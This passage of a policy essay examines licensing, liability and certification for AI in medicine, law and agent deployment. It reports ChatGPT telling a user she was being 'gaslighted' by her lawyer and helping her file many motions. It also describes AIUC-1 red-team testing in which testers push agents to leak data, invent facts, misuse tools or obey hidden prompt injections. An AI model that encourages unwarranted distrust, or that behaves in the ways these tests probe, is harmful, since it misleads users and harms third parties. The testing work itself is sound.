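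The principle is that whoever controls a decision should be liable for its errors. This works well if the supervisor examines each case. A doctor who has to approve hundreds of cases a day cannot do that, and would be liable for errors they had little chance of catching. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a 2026 article on misdiagnosis by AI, deals with this by distinguishing formal from meaningful oversight. Under its approach, liability would shift away from the clinician as meaningful human review decreased, even if a human still signed off.

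Bressman's rule also gives developers the least financial reason to be careful where mistakes do the most damage. A developer might prefer a restricted license, because someone else would then pay. A better rule would make developers share liability for faults in the model at every level of autonomy. AMA policy already supports something like this for autonomous systems. Under that policy, quoted in the AMA Private Practice Physicians Section's resolution *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), developers of these systems must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses and carry suitable insurance. Doctors benefit from this rule, but it also puts the cost on the party best able to fix the model.

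Emanuel and his co-authors argue that human review will eventually make care worse. Suppose an AI is right in 999 of 1,000 cases. If a doctor catches its one mistake but wrongly overrules it in two other cases, review has doubled the number of errors. If the AI were right in only 900 cases, a doctor who caught half of its mistakes and wrongly overruled it twice would cut the errors from 100 to 52. Whether review helps therefore depends on error rates that a licensing body would have to measure for each task.

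Under the Cicero Institute's act, the man's family would sue the company that held the license. Treating a patient who reasonably relies on the AI would create the same kind of duty a doctor has. The company must post a bond of at least $50,000 and carry malpractice insurance, for example $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. A total of $3 million may suit a single doctor, but three large claims would exhaust it, and an AI with a dangerous flaw could harm far more than three people. The act does require regulators to take the number of patients into account.

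While a license is provisional, the act also caps damages for pain, grief and other losses that have no market price, except in cases of gross negligence or worse. The state sets the amount. The institute defends the cap as a way to encourage companies to enter the market. If the man was retired, his family would have little lost income to claim, so the cap would apply to most of what they could recover, much as it would for a child's family.

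A family also has to prove what went wrong. The act requires companies to keep a copy of every version of their system for two years, so that investigators can replay a decision. The August text, unlike the January text, exempts another company's language model if the license holder cannot access it. Many medical products run on such a model, so the most important part of the record could be missing.

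### Fifty states and the FDA

If every state licensed AI separately, a developer might have to satisfy 50 boards with different standards. Both academic proposals would address this problem through federal law. Bressman and colleagues would ideally create a federal licensing board, with the FDA assessing models before release and state medical boards handling discipline. Bergman wants Congress to set up an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services, which would charge developers fees and certify competence nationwide. States would keep their powers over scope of practice, supervision and enforcement.

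In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) doubt whether bodies like medical boards can develop the expertise to judge AI. Bressman's division of labor partly addresses this concern, because the boards would not run the initial tests. But the boards would still have to decide whether a complaint stemmed from a flaw in the model or from a clinic's misuse of it.

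The Cicero Institute proposes an act that states could pass without waiting for Congress. A state that passed it would have to accept another state's full license for substantially similar services, unless that state's law protects patients materially less well, the company is in trouble with regulators there, or the company wants a wider scope than that license allows. This would spare companies most of the repeated work of getting licensed in each state. But if many states passed the same act, a state could not easily argue that another's law was weaker, even if the other state's director was much more lenient. Companies would then have reason to apply first wherever approval was easiest.

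A state license also cannot override federal law. In its summary, the Cicero Institute argues that the act regulates a service and leaves the code to the federal government. Doctronic says something similar about its renewals in Utah. The institute also presents automatic eligibility for FDA-cleared products as proof that the act works with the agency. A Class A service is a harder case because it has no FDA clearance. If the FDA decided that its software was a device, the company could have a valid state license and still be breaking federal law.

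The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill now before Congress, would combine the two systems for one task by letting FDA-authorized AI prescribe drugs without a human's approval.

### A board that can block restrictions

The Cicero Institute designed its act to prevent the kind of regulatory capture seen in North Carolina, where dentists used their board against cheaper competitors. The medical board would have no authority over licensed AI companies. A general rule that narrowed what these companies may do, or made it materially harder to enter the market, would need approval from two-thirds of the advisory board and written evidence of a risk to patients.

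This arrangement may favor applicants too much. A restriction needs two-thirds of the nine members, or six votes, so any four can block it, while a rule that widened the scope of AI would need no supermajority. Four seats go to experts in fields such as AI, health technology, ethics and patient safety. The act does not prevent all four from coming from the AI industry, although a state's general ethics rules might. The January version also let four members block a restriction, since it required eight votes out of eleven, and it gave four seats to such experts.

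Antitrust law, which stopped the dentists, offers no remedy against a board that lets in too much.

The institute replies that restrictions should rest on safety data, not "professional turf wars". The supermajority would also make it harder for the first license holders to keep later rivals out, and the director could still reject or suspend an unsafe company without a vote if the evidence supported it. These points are fair, but they do not explain why a safety rule should need more votes than a rule that relaxes safety. An ordinary majority on a board whose members do not profit from either side would guard against both kinds of capture.

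The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* copied much of the January text, including the two-thirds vote. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that neither this bill nor a similar one in Idaho passed, and that a co-founder of the software company Palantir founded the institute.

Doctors' groups still oppose the idea of an AI physician. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* gives the answer "Not AI". But the association has begun to discuss the terms on which AI might do clinical work. In October 2026 it published a framework under which AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce 2026, *AMA*). In December the Federation of State Medical Boards called for tighter oversight and accountability for AI that diagnoses patients or renews prescriptions (Landi 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability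 for autonomous clinical AI*). Its recommendations would take effect only if state boards adopted them.

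## AI legal services in England and the United States

England and Wales restrict much less legal work than most American states do, so a company may be free to sell an AI legal service in London that would be unlawful in Chicago. Medicine doesn't allow the same comparison. Every American state restricts the practice of medicine, so anyone who wants to license medical AI has to start by lifting a ban.

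In England and Wales, only qualified people may call themselves solicitors, though anyone may use the word "lawyer". The Legal Services Act 2007 also reserves six activities for authorized people and firms: conducting litigation, speaking for a client in court, preparing certain property documents, applying for probate, notarial work and administering oaths. Anyone may do other legal work for money, although immigration advice and claims management have their own rules. Most American states reserve the practice of law as a whole, which usually includes advising people about their own disputes and drafting documents for them.

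| Task for a paying client | England and Wales | Most US states |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining how the law applies to the client's dispute | Anyone | Licensed lawyers |
| Writing to the other side before a lawsuit | Anyone | Usually licensed lawyers |
| Filing the lawsuit | Authorized people and firms | Licensed lawyers |
| Arguing it in court | Authorized people, with some exceptions | Licensed lawyers |

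England's list of six reserved legal activities has little basis in risk analysis. Stephen Mayson, a professor who reviewed the act after ten years, called the activities "historical anachronisms" that often came out of political bargaining, as Nelson recounts in the *New Law Journal*. For example, filing a claim is reserved but advising on a settlement is not, even though bad advice to accept a low settlement can cost a client more than a badly completed claim form.

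### An AI law firm for small debts

In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms, announced that it had authorized Garfield AI, the first law firm whose services come entirely from an AI system. Garfield recovers unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims courts. Its founders are Philip Young, a commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how it works:

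1. The user uploads the unpaid invoice and any contract. Garfield checks whether the claim is too old and whether the debtor is solvent, and advises whether there is a case.
2. It drafts a polite reminder for £2, or for £7.50 a formal letter that threatens court action. The letter discloses that Garfield is an AI system.
3. It analyzes the debtor's reply, asks the user for any missing facts and drafts a response.
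4. If the debtor still does not pay, it starts a claim, and it can ask for judgment by default if the debtor ignores the claim.
5. If the debtor fights the claim, it prepares the papers for trial, including a written outline of the argument.

Young told the Law Gazette that the system can do everything except argue in court. A rule-based program has overall control, and a language model works under it.

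The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) took eight months to approve Garfield. It asked how the firm would check its work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The system may not propose case law, which language models are prone to inventing, and it needs the client's approval for every step. The SRA does not appear to have set an examination or a maximum error rate. It judged the firm's procedures, and any regulator that licenses deployers would mostly have to do the same.

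Named solicitors are responsible for everything Garfield's system produces and for anything that goes wrong. Utah, by contrast, promised not to discipline the physician named on Doctronic's renewals merely for relying on the AI. Garfield must also carry the minimum insurance that the SRA requires of every law firm. No claim it handles can exceed £10,000, so an insurer should easily be able to cover a single mistake, but one fault repeated across thousands of claims would cost much more.

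The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) needed no new statute to license a technology-only company in England. It applied its ordinary rules and held human professionals responsible for the software. In February 2026 it authorized another technology-only firm, LawFairy, which assesses eligibility for visas and citizenship. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) describes LawFairy as delivering its services entirely through AI, but Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* classes it as non-AI because it applies coded rules and does not generate text. LawFairy refers questions that need judgment, such as whether an applicant is credible, to a human.

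### Garfield's first year

Garfield says that its users started more than 600 claims in just over a year and that it recovered or resolved more than £500,000, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. That averages a little over £800 per claim started. Garfield has not said how many claims failed.

Garfield's first trial was in May 2026. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, sued a client for £7,000, and the client counterclaimed. Garfield drafted her claim, her answer to the counterclaim and four witness statements. A barrister, Dominic Li, argued the case for three hours at Wandsworth County Court, and she won the full amount. She paid Garfield about £400, according to PYMNTS's *For $500, an AI Beat 2 Lawyers in UK Court*. Barristers normally charge separately. The Law Gazette reports that both sides had barristers and that the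 judgment is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how much Garfield's documents contributed to the win.

On a television program in 2025, Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepared a claim for a builder who was owed £4,500. The trainee's supervisor then assessed both sets of papers without knowing who had written which.

| | Garfield | Trainee solicitor |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under 10 minutes | 4 hours |
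| Price, including tax | £120 | £1,080 |
| Supervisor's preference | | Preferred, because it had more information |

The supervisor called Garfield's version "a good attempt" but thought a judge would have to ask quite a few questions, according to Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*. The comparison covered only one claim and had one assessor, who may have recognized her own trainee's style. Even so, for many small claims the price matters more than the difference in quality. The trainee's fee would have taken 24 percent of the builder's debt and Garfield's under 3 percent, and the builder said he would choose the AI.

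Young says that Taquidir could not afford lawyers and that her case would not have existed without Garfield. Supporters of AI legal services hope for this sort of access. But some users already have legal help. Among the law firms that use Garfield, 60 percent were chasing their own unpaid bills, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*.

### The Mazur litigation

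While Garfield was finding its first customers, the English courts were deciding who may "carry on the conduct of litigation", the reserved activity that matters most to Garfield. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys had hired another firm to sue Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart for unpaid fees. They objected that an employee of the hired firm who was not an authorized solicitor had been running the lawsuit. In 2025, the High Court agreed with them, ruling that such an employee may support a solicitor but may not conduct litigation, even under supervision. Anyone who did so was committing a crime, unless they did not know, and could not have been expected to know, that they were committing one.

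The ruling threatened the common practice of letting clerks file routine claims, which solicitors had done since Victorian times. Young said it had also led several firms with large caseloads to approach him, because Garfield might keep their business viable. He argued that software is not a "person" under the act and so cannot commit the offense. On his reading, a legal executive who had run hundreds of cases could no longer file a document, but a program could prepare it for a solicitor to send.

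The Law Society, which represents solicitors, advised its members that the use of AI to make key decisions in a case "remains unresolved", according to Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur on AI*.

On March 31, 2026, in *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026), the Court of Appeal overturned the High Court's decision. Sir Colin Birss held that the statute's "conduct of litigation" means the tasks, and that to "carry on" those tasks means to direct, control and take responsibility for them. A clerk may therefore do any of the tasks on behalf of a solicitor who keeps control. The solicitor may need to approve each step of unusual work in advance, but for routine work it may be enough to meet the clerk regularly and check a sample.

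Lady Justice Andrews added that the clerk must "in truth" be acting for the authorized individual, as quoted in Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 58* (2026). Otherwise, the clerk commits an offense. In April the court amended its judgment to make clear that a firm does not risk a criminal offense merely by supervising badly, according to Legal Futures' *CA clarifies Mazur ruling after Law Society application* (2026). Poor supervision is a matter for the SRA.

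### What Mazur means for work done by AI

The judgment is about human staff, but its reasoning seems to apply to Garfield too. If a solicitor directs the work and is responsible for it, it should not matter much whether a clerk or a program drafted the documents. The Court of Appeal's summary, *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), also lists seven steps that probably fall outside the reserved activity, including giving legal advice, gathering evidence and all work before a lawsuit starts. Young says that 70 to 80 percent of Garfield's cases end before a lawsuit starts. Most of what Garfield does would therefore be legal in England without any license. Authorization lets it take cases to court and, much like a certificate, shows customers that a regulator has looked at the firm.

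The law is less clear when a solicitor is responsible on paper but does not control the work. Datoo, a member of the Law Society's council, points out that the 2007 act does not specify when an AI system stops being a tool and begins to run the litigation. If the system picks the next step, writes the document and files it, and a solicitor only clicks to approve, he thinks the solicitor may be there just to take the blame when something goes wrong. Lady Justice Andrews's test supports the same conclusion, but nobody has applied it to software.

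The SRA has not settled the point either. Its guidance of June 2026, *Effective supervision*, requires appropriate human review of AI output and an authorized individual who keeps ultimate responsibility, but it covers AI in only two short paragraphs. One of its invented case studies, about human paralegals, may be more useful. In it, six paralegals used a template for advice on leases after the developer had changed its terms. Their supervisor did not check their work unless they asked her a question, and nobody noticed the mistake for more than five years.

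Sampling would have caught that error quickly because it affected so many letters, but it is much worse at finding rare errors. A solicitor who reads 50 documents is almost certain to see a fault that affects one in ten, but has only about a 40 percent chance of seeing one that affects one in a hundred. Young planned from the start to move from checking every document to checking a sample, but according to Thomas, a lawyer was still checking each document drafted by a language model as of April 2026.

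Young now doubts that this check is worth having. He told Thomas that human lawyers rarely change what Garfield writes, so the human "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". The lawyers may be checking carefully and finding little wrong, which would support his view, or they may have stopped reading closely after approving hundreds of good documents. Either would result in few changes. Garfield could find out which is happening by planting known errors among the documents and counting how many the lawyers find. Until somebody does this, the SRA has little reason to drop the check.

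The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the New Law Journal. In *Ayinde*, a well-known case, lawyers cited judgments in court that did not exist, and the court referred them to their regulators. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a formal warning to the profession, states that AI has no legal personality and that solicitors remain accountable however they prepare their work.

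### DoNotPay and the untested "robot lawyer"

As far as Thomas could find, no American regulator had authorized a firm like Garfield by April 2026. Even so, companies sold legal help from software. The best known was DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer".

In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged DoNotPay with deceiving its customers. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's order, finalized in early 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of the service. The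 company may no longer claim without evidence that it can replace any professional service.

The FTC used general advertising rules, which apply to any product, and did not accuse DoNotPay of practicing law without a license. The order works somewhat like title protection, since DoNotPay may keep selling its service if it drops the claim. Unlike California's AB 489, the order lets DoNotPay make the claim again if it tests the product and the results are good enough, which gives companies a reason to find out how well their products work.

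But this rule is a weak safeguard for customers. The FTC acted years after the first of these subscribers signed up, and it did not publish a standard for robot lawyers to meet. A company can also avoid the rule, without testing anything, by saying nothing about replacing lawyers.

### Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI

The insurer Nippon Life has accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of practicing law without a license, an accusation that DoNotPay avoided. *Nippon v. Open AI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI did so in Illinois by helping a woman named Graciela Dela Torre.

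Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon Life, and the court permanently closed her case. Unhappy with the result, she uploaded her correspondence with her lawyer to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted". The reply was yes, according to Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire*. She fired her lawyers and went back to court on her own. Nippon Life alleges that she filed 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices and statements with ChatGPT's help. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that when the judge refused to reopen the case, she used ChatGPT to start a new one.

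Nippon Life also accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract and of abuse of process. It seeks $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages (*OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*). In May 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court in Chicago to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practice law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). The judge does not appear to have ruled by early December.

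Both sides agree that ChatGPT is not a lawyer. Nippon Life stresses that ChatGPT can pass a bar exam but that no state has admitted it. The lack of a license does not by itself help OpenAI, because unauthorized practice is by definition practicing law without one. OpenAI also needs its argument that producing text at a user's request is not practicing law.

Nippon Life can reply that ChatGPT applied the law to Dela Torre's dispute and drafted her motions, as a lawyer would have. OpenAI's better answer is probably that Dela Torre represented herself, as she was entitled to, and decided what to file. People who represent themselves have long used books and forms, though ChatGPT, unlike a book, can read someone's letters and encourage her to distrust her lawyer. OpenAI could also invoke the free-speech limits that pose problems for state bans on AI therapy.

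Nippon Life complains that its opponent's cheap legal help from OpenAI cost it money. Such a complaint is unusual, because rules on unauthorized practice mainly protect clients from bad advice, and Nippon Life was never OpenAI's client. It isn't a competitor either, so regulatory capture does not explain the lawsuit.

If Nippon Life won its claim of unauthorized practice of law, OpenAI might have to stop ChatGPT from discussing users' own legal problems in Illinois. People who have good cases but can't afford a lawyer would lose the most. The other two claims are narrower, because a court could order OpenAI to pay for harm to a user's opponent without ruling that all legal help from a chatbot is illegal.

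An English court would probably treat Dela Torre as conducting her own case, since she filed the papers that ChatGPT drafted. The Court of Appeal explained in *Mazur* that people may run their own lawsuits but may not hand them over to an unauthorized third party. In earlier cases, the outcome depended on whether the helper had done mechanical tasks or had taken responsibility for the case. An AI agent that chose each step and filed the papers itself would be closer to taking over the case without authorization, and the court would then have to decide whether the company behind it had taken responsibility.

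### State reforms and bills

Utah and Arizona have begun to allow new kinds of legal business, including ones built on technology, according to Thomas. Most American states, however, do not let non-lawyers own a share of a law firm. Garfield has outside investors and a physicist as a co-founder, so in most states it could not set up as a law firm, however good its software was.

New York legislators have moved in the other direction with a bill that would stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. It seems to be the bill the state senate passed in May 2026. It would have applied more clearly to DoNotPay's slogan than to ChatGPT's help for Dela Torre, because nobody alleges that ChatGPT claimed to be her lawyer.

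CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators, summarizes an opinion piece under the title *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*. The piece proposes an approach between these two, leaving the algorithm unlicensed but requiring the companies behind it to test its accuracy, keep records and pay for foreseeable harm. Garfield already has similar duties as a law firm.

### Opponents, and mistakes that no judge sees

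Cheaper lawsuits help people with bad claims as well as people with good ones. Young mentioned as a benefit that Taquidir's case had created work for the other side's lawyers. Her opponent, who had to pay them, may not have considered that a benefit, and neither would Nippon Life. Garfield advises its users whether they have a case, and its solicitors are allowed to put only properly arguable points to a court. People who draft a motion with a general chatbot have no professional involved who might refuse to submit it.

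A lawsuit forces someone other than the client to respond, so the client's willingness to accept cheap or poor work does not settle whether it should be allowed. This is a better reason for reserving litigation than the historical ones Mayson criticized. The risk of private advice falls mostly on the client, and England leaves clients free to choose who advises them. The American rule restricts both litigation and advice, which makes sense only if clients seriously misjudge the advice they buy or if going without help does them little harm.

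English clients give up some protection when they use an unregulated chatbot. If they lose money through it, they have only contract, negligence and consumer law to rely on, whereas a client who loses money through Garfield's mistake can turn to its insurer, the SRA and the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about regulated lawyers. Sönke Lund, a lawyer whom Thomas interviewed, doubts that complaints bodies are ready to deal with even regulated firms when no individual lawyer exercised judgment in the case.

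The person who receives Garfield's letter is in a worse position than the client. If 70 to 80 percent of debts settle after a letter, at most about 300 of every 1,000 go on to court. Young says that defendants contest only 2 to 5 percent of cases. Some recipients may have paid money they did not owe because they feared a judgment or could not face a dispute. The solicitor who checks the letter sees only what the user uploaded, just as Doctronic's reviewers saw only what its AI had gathered. A low number of complaints would therefore be poor evidence of how many errors occur.

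The SRA promised to monitor Garfield closely but does not appear to have published any results. Nobody seems to have compared Garfield's clients with people who hired a solicitor or filed alone, or to have measured how often unlicensed AI advice goes wrong in either country. Defendants who did not respond to a claim can ask the court to cancel the default judgment. The SRA may be able to find out how often they succeed against Garfield's users compared with other small creditors, which would be useful.

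## Voluntary certification of AI agents

Nobody needs a license to sell an AI agent that answers customer complaints or writes software. A company thinking of buying one still has to decide whether to trust it, and few buyers can test an agent themselves. Private certifiers now offer to test agents. The developer pays to have its agent examined and, if the agent passes, gets a certificate to show customers.

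One such certificate, AIUC-1, belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The startup launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*.

### How an agent gets the certificate

*Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that AIUC-1 sets 51 requirements. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. AIUC's founders said in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that AIUC wrote the requirements after meeting more than 500 people at companies that use AI agents. The podcast's host has invested in AIUC.

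The developer first chooses which agent to submit. The rest of the process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1*. Sigman works for Schellman, the first auditing firm that AIUC approved. There are four steps:

1. AIUC compares the agent and the developer's policies with the standard and identifies the gaps.
2. AIUC helps the developer close them.
3. AIUC attacks the agent. It tries to make the agent leak data, invent facts, misuse its tools or obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document (a prompt injection).
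4. An auditing firm reviews the evidence and writes a report. AIUC then issues the certificate, as Sensiba, another of the auditors, explains.

Some requirements involve real tests. For example, an outside party must try at least every three months to push the agent into giving harmful answers or answers outside its job (CompliancePoint, *What is AIUC-1*). For other requirements, such as having a plan for AI failures, the auditor reads the developer's documents. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and harm to society (*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*).

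The certificate lasts a year, and the developer must accept new tests every quarter. The founders put the annual price at five to six figures, depending on how much the product does and what could go wrong.

Rune Kvist, one of the founders, said that some kinds of attack succeed up to 25 percent of the time in the first round of testing, and that fixes often cut that rate by 90 percent, which would bring 25 percent down to 2.5 percent. But this improvement is against attacks the testers know about. The podcast's host cited a study in which human attackers got past every defense they faced. Kvist replied that no system is unbreakable and that deciding when to stop testing is a judgment call.

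AIUC-1 covers only part of what people usually mean by competence. Its reliability tests check for invented facts and unauthorized use of tools, but don't measure whether a support agent solves customers' problems or a coding agent writes good code. The German Meister title, by contrast, requires an examination in the trade. AIUC's founders compare their certificate to the UL mark on electrical goods, which insurers helped create after electric wiring began causing house fires. The UL mark on a lamp means that it is unlikely to start a fire, but doesn't cover the quality of its light.

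### What buyers and insurers do with it

A large company that wants to buy an agent asks the developer for its AIUC-1 report, which lists the agent's safeguards and test results. The buyer then decides whether these are good enough, since a hospital may need more caution than a shop.

Lovable, which builds software from plain-language instructions, became the first coding platform to get the certificate. About 80 percent of its users have no technical background, Stan reports, so they would struggle to check its work. The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get an AIUC-1-based insurance policy for voice agents.

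AIUC ties the price and availability of insurance to the audit, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI* (2025). Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but few involve AI agents, so the founders' solution is to use test results instead. Suppose that an attack leaks customer data in 2 percent of tests, and that each leak costs $50,000. If 1,000 real attackers try it in a year, the insurer should expect 20 leaks, or $1 million in losses. If only 10 try, the expected loss is $10,000. Tests can help the insurer estimate the 2 percent, but it still has to guess how many people will attack, which in this example changes the price a hundredfold.

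Coverager reports that the policies cover losses of up to $50 million, far more than the $3 million in total cover that the Cicero Institute's bill gives as an example for medical AI. But ElevenLabs says customers have deployed more than three million voice agents on its platform. If one fault affected all of them, $50 million would come to less than $17 per agent.

Insurance settles who pays, up to the policy limit, without anyone having to establish legal fault. A policy can pay a fixed sum as soon as a defined failure occurs, so the customer does not have to wait for a court ruling.

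### Certifying the company instead

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to manage its AI. A company can have an outside body certify that it meets the standard.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| What gets the certificate | A particular agent | A company's system for managing AI |
| Who wrote the standard | A startup | International standards bodies |
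| Who approves the auditors | The same startup | Separate accreditation bodies |
| Whether testers attack the agent | Yes, every quarter | No |

ISO/IEC 42001 certification doesn't require anyone to test a company's agents, so a certified company may still sell one that leaks data. The certificate does have an advantage for products that change often, because a new model can immediately make recent test results worthless, while the company's procedures for checking new models stay the same. The regulator that authorized Garfield, the English debt-recovery firm, also mostly judged the firm's procedures. Zeltser advises buyers to look for both certificates.

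### The TRUSTe privacy seal

TRUSTe, which later became TrustArc, sold websites a seal that was supposed to show that they had sound privacy policies. The company said it verified those policies, but it often made no checks, according to Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They also cite a 2009 paper by the economist Benjamin Edelman, who found that websites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it.

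The websites that least deserve a seal often have the most to gain from it. Suppose a seal costs 20. A well-known honest shop gains only 10, because customers already trust it. A dishonest site gains 50, because few visitors would otherwise give it their data. If the certifier checks nothing, only the dishonest site buys the seal.

Now suppose the certifier rejects 80 percent of dishonest applicants and keeps their fees. A dishonest site can expect to gain 0.2 × 50 = 10, which is less than the fee of 20, so it stops applying. As visitors learn that sites with the seal are more likely to be honest, the seal may become worth more than 20 to honest sites. It would become worth more to dishonest sites too, but they still wouldn't apply unless it was worth more than 100 to them.

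Careful checks would therefore solve the problem, but the certifier has little reason to start making them. In this example, it would lose all its customers until honest sites joined. Competition among certifiers can make this worse. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them, and an agency that gave low ratings risked losing business to a more generous rival.

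### Conflicts of interest at AIUC

Developers also pay AIUC, which writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites another critic, Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at each of these steps. AIUC also helps developers prepare for its own tests. Auditing firms have a similar problem, because developers choose among them and they compete for repeat business.

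The founders answer that insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict. Under the arrangement they described, established insurers carry the risk and pay AIUC based on how profitable the policies are. If certified agents cause large losses, AIUC earns little or nothing from the insurance, and the insurers may stop working with it. TRUSTe had no comparable stake in how its certified websites behaved.

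This is a real safeguard, but it has gaps. A developer can buy the certificate without the insurance, in which case AIUC collects a fee but shares in no loss. Even on insured agents, AIUC risks only its own earnings, which may be much less than the harm. Insurers also lose money only when someone makes a claim. If a support agent wrongly refuses thousands of $30 refunds, most customers will probably give up, and AIUC's earnings will not fall.

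AIUC's buyers may be its best protection against becoming another TRUSTe. Website visitors glanced at TRUSTe's seal for a few seconds, but a bank has a security team that can read the whole report and complain if the agent doesn't perform as described. A small business without such a team is more likely to rely on the certificate without reading the report.

### Legal protection for certified developers

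Several states are considering or setting up a public version of this system. Private bodies called independent verification organizations would assess AI products from developers who choose to take part. Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers, developed the approach and promotes it across the country.

| Where | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 813, a framework for verification organizations | Signed in September 2026 |
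| Connecticut | HB 5222, which includes a voluntary pilot | Passed by the legislature in May 2026 |
| Virginia | A study of the model and of licensing the organizations | Enacted; report due by November 1, 2026 |
| Ohio and Minnesota | Bills to license the organizations | Introduced |
| Congress | FRONTIER Act, which includes independent verification | Introduced |

California also created a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). In November the governor released a roadmap for carrying out the state's new AI laws (Fathom, 2026). Connecticut sets the safety standards itself, and verification organizations assess products against them, which at least prevents a certifier from writing an easy standard for its own customers (Fathom, 2026).

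Supporters and critics disagree about how much legal protection, if any, a certificate should bring. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes the original proposal, in which a company that met a heightened standard of care in some area, such as children's safety, would get some protection from liability. An earlier version of SB 813 along these lines stalled in 2025. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said the 2026 version would change the type of protection.

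There are reasonable arguments for offering certified developers some legal protection. Developers may not volunteer for certification without a reward. A developer that has taken every known precaution can still face years of lawsuits, while with certification it would know in advance what it has to do.

AIUC's other founder, Rajiv Dattani, objected that SB 813 did not make the companies that create a risk bear it. He had a commercial interest in opposing the bill, because a company with legal protection needs less insurance, but AIUC might also have earned fees as a verification organization under the bill.

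The lesson of TRUSTe strengthens his objection. Suppose a careful developer expects $1 million a year in legal claims and a careless one expects $10 million. Protection from half of all claims is worth $500,000 a year to the careful developer and $5 million to the careless one, who can therefore afford to spend ten times as much on finding a lenient certifier. A liability shield makes accurate testing more important, but it also gives the worst applicants more reason to evade it.

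A weaker form of protection would avoid much of this. A court could accept the certificate as evidence that the developer took care, but let the victim show that the test missed the relevant danger or that the developer changed the product afterward. Careful developers would still benefit, but careless ones would gain much less from a certificate they did not deserve.

### Making certifiers accurate

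The best evidence on certifiers' incentives comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published a two-year experiment in which they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund, rechecked some of their measurements and later rewarded accuracy. With these changes, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

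Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much each contributed. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging an AI agent. But the experiment shows that auditors who go easy on their customers can do better work when they no longer depend on those customers for business. AIUC could copy part of the experiment's design by assigning auditing firms itself instead of letting developers choose.

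Random retesting would suit AI agents particularly well. AIUC tests every quarter, and a developer that knows the date could tighten its safeguards for that week. A tester could instead sign up as an ordinary customer on a random day and try the version other customers use. This would cost little because, unlike a factory inspection, it requires no site visit.

Publishing results would help buyers who cannot demand a private report. Certifiers may reasonably keep the details of successful attacks secret, but they could publish how often each kind of attack worked, against which version of the agent, and when. Outsiders could then check whether agents with good scores had fewer accidents.

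Certifiers could also be liable for careless work. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission charged TRUSTe with failing more than 1,000 times to do annual rechecks it had promised. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, or less than $200 per missed check, which is probably too little to change a certifier's behavior. Letting buyers sue would be a stronger threat, although a certifier that feared ruin over one mistake might refuse to certify anything new.

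Accreditation adds a second layer, in which an outside body examines the certifier. ISO/IEC (2025) published rules for organizations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. The British firm BSI is accredited by three bodies to do this. BSI also audits the operational controls for AIUC-1 (BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), but AIUC approves it for that work. The ISO/IEC rules date from July 2025, so it is too early to tell whether they make certificates more accurate. Accreditors may also depend on fees from the certifiers they examine, so accreditation can repeat the original conflict of interest.

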